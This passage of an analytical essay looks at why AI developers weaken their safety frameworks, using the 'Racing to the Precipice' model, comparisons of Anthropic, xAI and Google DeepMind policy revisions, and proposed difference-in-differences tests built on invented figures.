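Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how competition alone could make developers cut safety. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

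score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, because it matters who built the AI only if the AI works. The cut therefore gains the team ε × se/μ. It costs ε/n, which is the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the team's chance of winning. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

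s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

When *e* and μ both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity *e* lowers the chance to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two. A larger μ also lowers the chance of disaster, because differences in capability then matter more than the time a team saves by skipping precautions.

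The two teams would both do better by cooperating: each has an expected payoff of 0.25 in the race and 0.5 if both take every precaution. But if both did, either could gain by taking slightly fewer precautions. Karnofsky doubts that the real race is like this. He thinks some developers near the front would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and not want to join it.

In the model, safety falls whenever another team enters, even though no team passes a test or finishes a set of safeguards. If μ is 1 and *e* is 0.8, two teams choose a safety level of about 0.63, and a third team's entry lowers it to 0.42. If one of the original teams had passed a safety evaluation in the month the third team arrived, an outsider could easily have blamed the evaluation for the fall.

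Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. When every team knows every other team's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one that is a full point ahead takes every precaution. In the two-team example, knowing each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. Publishing a model's capability evaluation could therefore speed up the race, even if nobody relaxes after passing it. Anthropic's current policy resembles the leader's rule, since the company accepts delays mainly when it has a clear lead.

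The model assumes a single race with one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down, that capability is fixed, and that no customer or regulator rewards care. Real developers release AI models repeatedly, and some safety work makes a product easier to sell. Armstrong and colleagues show that competition could produce a decline in safety without any milestone, but we can't use their model to estimate how much of the actual record competition explains.

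### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in what they imply about developers that have completed nothing.

| Explanation | When effort or promises should fall | Which commitments should weaken | Developers that cleared no milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easing off | Soon after the milestone | Those about later levels | No similar fall |
| Competition | When a rival enters or catches up | Those that cost the most time, at any level | A similar fall if they face the same rivals |
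| Unreachable goals | When staff work out what the next level requires | Only those that look impossible | A similar fall if they promised the same things |
| Weaker political pressure | When governments lose interest | Those meant to prepare for laws or satisfy officials | A similar fall if they answer to the same governments |
| A badly designed promise | After staff have tried to follow it | Those that caused trouble, with replacements | A similar fall if they copied the design |

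A milestone can also trigger one of the other causes, for instance if staff discover faults in the policy while carrying it out. Effort would then fall soon after the milestone, just as it would if staff had relaxed.

### How well the predictions fit

Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4's tests almost two months before ASL-3 took effect, which counts against the idea that clearing the earlier milestone reduced effort on the later one. Staff could have relaxed early because they expected to finish ASL-3 soon, but the other explanations don't need that assumption.

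xAI is the most useful comparison, because it weakened commitments without ever completing anything like ASL-3. In its February draft, xAI (2025) left the limits for dangerous knowledge to a later version and printed "X%" where the numbers would go. It then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final framework, as Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). The August version, in which xAI (2025) set its honesty limit, also required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The company said it planned to add more limits. The framework had no series of levels, so xAI could not finish one and neglect the next. Even so, the company dropped the numerical honesty limit in June 2026.

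This favours a cause that xAI shared with Anthropic, such as competition or the political climate. But xAI isn't a perfect comparison. Someone could say it had also reached milestones, since it had published a framework, installed filters against biological and chemical weapons, and released models that met its honesty limit. It may also have had little safety work to cut back. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* claims that the company had only a few safety staff and did no safety research. If xAI never took its framework seriously, it could have weakened it for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's.

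The wording of other frameworks also points towards competition. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals are less careful in October 2024, and OpenAI added one in April 2025. Zhu records that in September 2025 Google DeepMind began letting comparisons with competitors inform its release decisions. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, but it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. However, a company can use a clause about rivals as an excuse, and these companies may have copied the idea from one another.

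Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards while loosening its plans for later levels. We would expect this if clearing the early milestone had reduced its effort on later ones, or if the later goals were unreachable. Competition can also explain it, because Anthropic had already done most of the work on the ASL-3 safeguards and would have saved little time by dropping them.

However, Anthropic weakened some promises about ASL-3 itself. Version 2.2 of its policy said that if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security, the company would pause training until that security was in place. It also promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Version 3.0 dropped the deletion promise and replaced the pause with one that applies mainly when Anthropic is in the lead. Anthropic could have kept both promises in 2026, because the security was already in place. Competition explains these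 changes better than unreachable goals do, since both promises could have forced the company to stop. The promises also mattered less once Anthropic had met the standard, so it may simply have been revising outdated terms.

There is little evidence on political pressure. If governments' loss of interest were the main cause, new laws should have slowed the weakening of commitments. Zhu found that weakenings made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 72 percent afterwards. The drop is small, but the law doesn't forbid a company from weakening its framework, so even a strong effect of politics might not appear in these figures.

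Competition can't explain everything either. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place as a precaution, without compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that cared only about beating its competitors would have waited for that evidence.

### The test nobody has run

A better test would compare the change in effort at a developer that completed a milestone with the change over the same months at one that didn't. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

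effect of the milestone = change at developer A − change at developer B

In this invented example, developer A finishes a set of safeguards at the end of June. Developer B builds similar models for the same market but doesn't finish a set of safeguards that year. The figures include only hours spent preparing for the next level.

| Invented figures: staff hours per month on the next level | January to June | July to December | Change |
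|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (milestone in June) | 4,000 | 3,400 | −600 |
| Developer B (no milestone) | 3,000 | 2,700 | −300 |

Developer A's hours fell by 600, but if a new rival or a change in politics reduced each company's hours by 300, the milestone accounts for only the other 300. This assumes that A would otherwise have lost the same number of hours as B. If A would instead have lost the same proportion, 10 percent, it would have ended the year at 3,600 hours, and the milestone would account for only 200 of the lost hours. Researchers should choose between these assumptions before they see the results, ideally by checking which one fitted the two companies in earlier years.

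The estimate also depends on the starting period. Suppose A had been spending 4,500 hours a month on the next level until the spring, when it moved staff off that work to finish the current level. Assuming B's hours had been steady, A's fall measured from before the move is 1,100 hours and the estimated effect is −800. A comparison that began in January would miss most of it.

With so few developers, even a perfect comparison might prove little. Suppose researchers measured effort on later safety work at all twelve companies that have safety frameworks, and only one had completed a milestone. If the milestone had no effect and the companies were otherwise alike, that company would still have a 1 in 12 chance of showing the largest fall in effort, or about 8 percent. That is above the usual 5 percent cut-off for statistical significance. If two companies had completed milestones and showed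 the two largest falls, the chance would be 1 in 66, or 1.5 percent.

Developers also choose when to declare a level complete. A company might do so because its managers have already decided to move the staff elsewhere, in which case that decision caused both the milestone and the fall in safety effort. A regulator that introduced compulsory audits could reduce this problem by choosing at random which developers to audit first.

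The next level is usually harder than the last, so A's staff might lose hope of reaching it while B's staff have not yet studied what it requires. Researchers comparing the two teams would then count discouragement as an effect of the milestone. To avoid this, they would need to make sure B's staff had studied the same requirements, and ask both teams whether they thought they could meet them.

Finally, rivals react to one another. If A's new safeguards embarrassed B into doing more safety work, B's hours would rise and A would seem to have eased off by comparison, even if A's hours had stayed the same. Companies in another market would be less likely to react, but they would also be less similar to A.

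### A cheaper test using published frameworks

Nobody outside the companies has these staffing figures, but Zhu has published the frameworks and the coding of all 710 commitments. Researchers could use them to test whether a developer's commitments about levels it has not yet reached weaken more after it clears a lower one. This test would measure promises instead of effort, but it wouldn't need the companies' help.

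Zhu's categories show whether a commitment concerns security, testing, disclosure and so on, but not which safety level it belongs to. Researchers would first have to sort the commitments in each older version into those about current safeguards, those about higher levels and those about neither. They should do this without seeing the newer version, so that knowing what happened can't influence them. They would then calculate, for each revision:

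gap = share of higher-level commitments weakened − share of current-level commitments weakened

The percentages of higher-level and current commitments that a developer weakens should both be calculated from all commitments of that type, including those that stayed the same. In another invented example, a developer weakens 50 percent of its higher-level commitments and 40 percent of its current ones before a milestone, then 85 percent of its higher-level commitments and 45 percent of its current ones after it. The gap grows by 30 points, from 10 to 40. If the gap at a developer with no milestone grew from 10 points to 30 over the same period, the milestone could account for only 10 points of the first developer's 30-point increase.

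Zhu's counts are not enough for this, even for Anthropic, because they compare version 1.0 with 2.0 and version 2.2 with 3.0, skipping the two revisions just before ASL-3 took effect. One of those revisions dropped the promise to define ASL-4's tests. Leaving it out would hide some of the weakening that came before the milestone and make easing off afterwards look more likely than it should.

The result could also depend on which company Anthropic is compared with. With all levels combined, Zhu's counts imply that Anthropic weakened 64 percent of its commitments in the earlier of those two revisions and 81 percent in the later one, a rise of 17 points. The share rose from 40 percent to 50 in xAI's two largest revisions and fell from 52 percent to 15 at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's rise is therefore about 7 points larger than expected if xAI is the baseline, and about 53 points larger if Google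 DeepMind is.

If the gap widens after a milestone, the developer may have eased off, or the later goals may have been unreachable. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by dividing the higher-level commitments again, into those the developer could not have met and those it could easily have kept. If unreachable goals were the cause, only the commitments that were out of reach should weaken, whereas a developer that had eased off might drop the easy ones too.

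In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped at least one promise that was hard to keep, security against state attackers, and at least one that was not, keeping a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The new Risk Reports may serve some of the same purpose as that list, so the coders would also have to decide when a new commitment replaces an old one.
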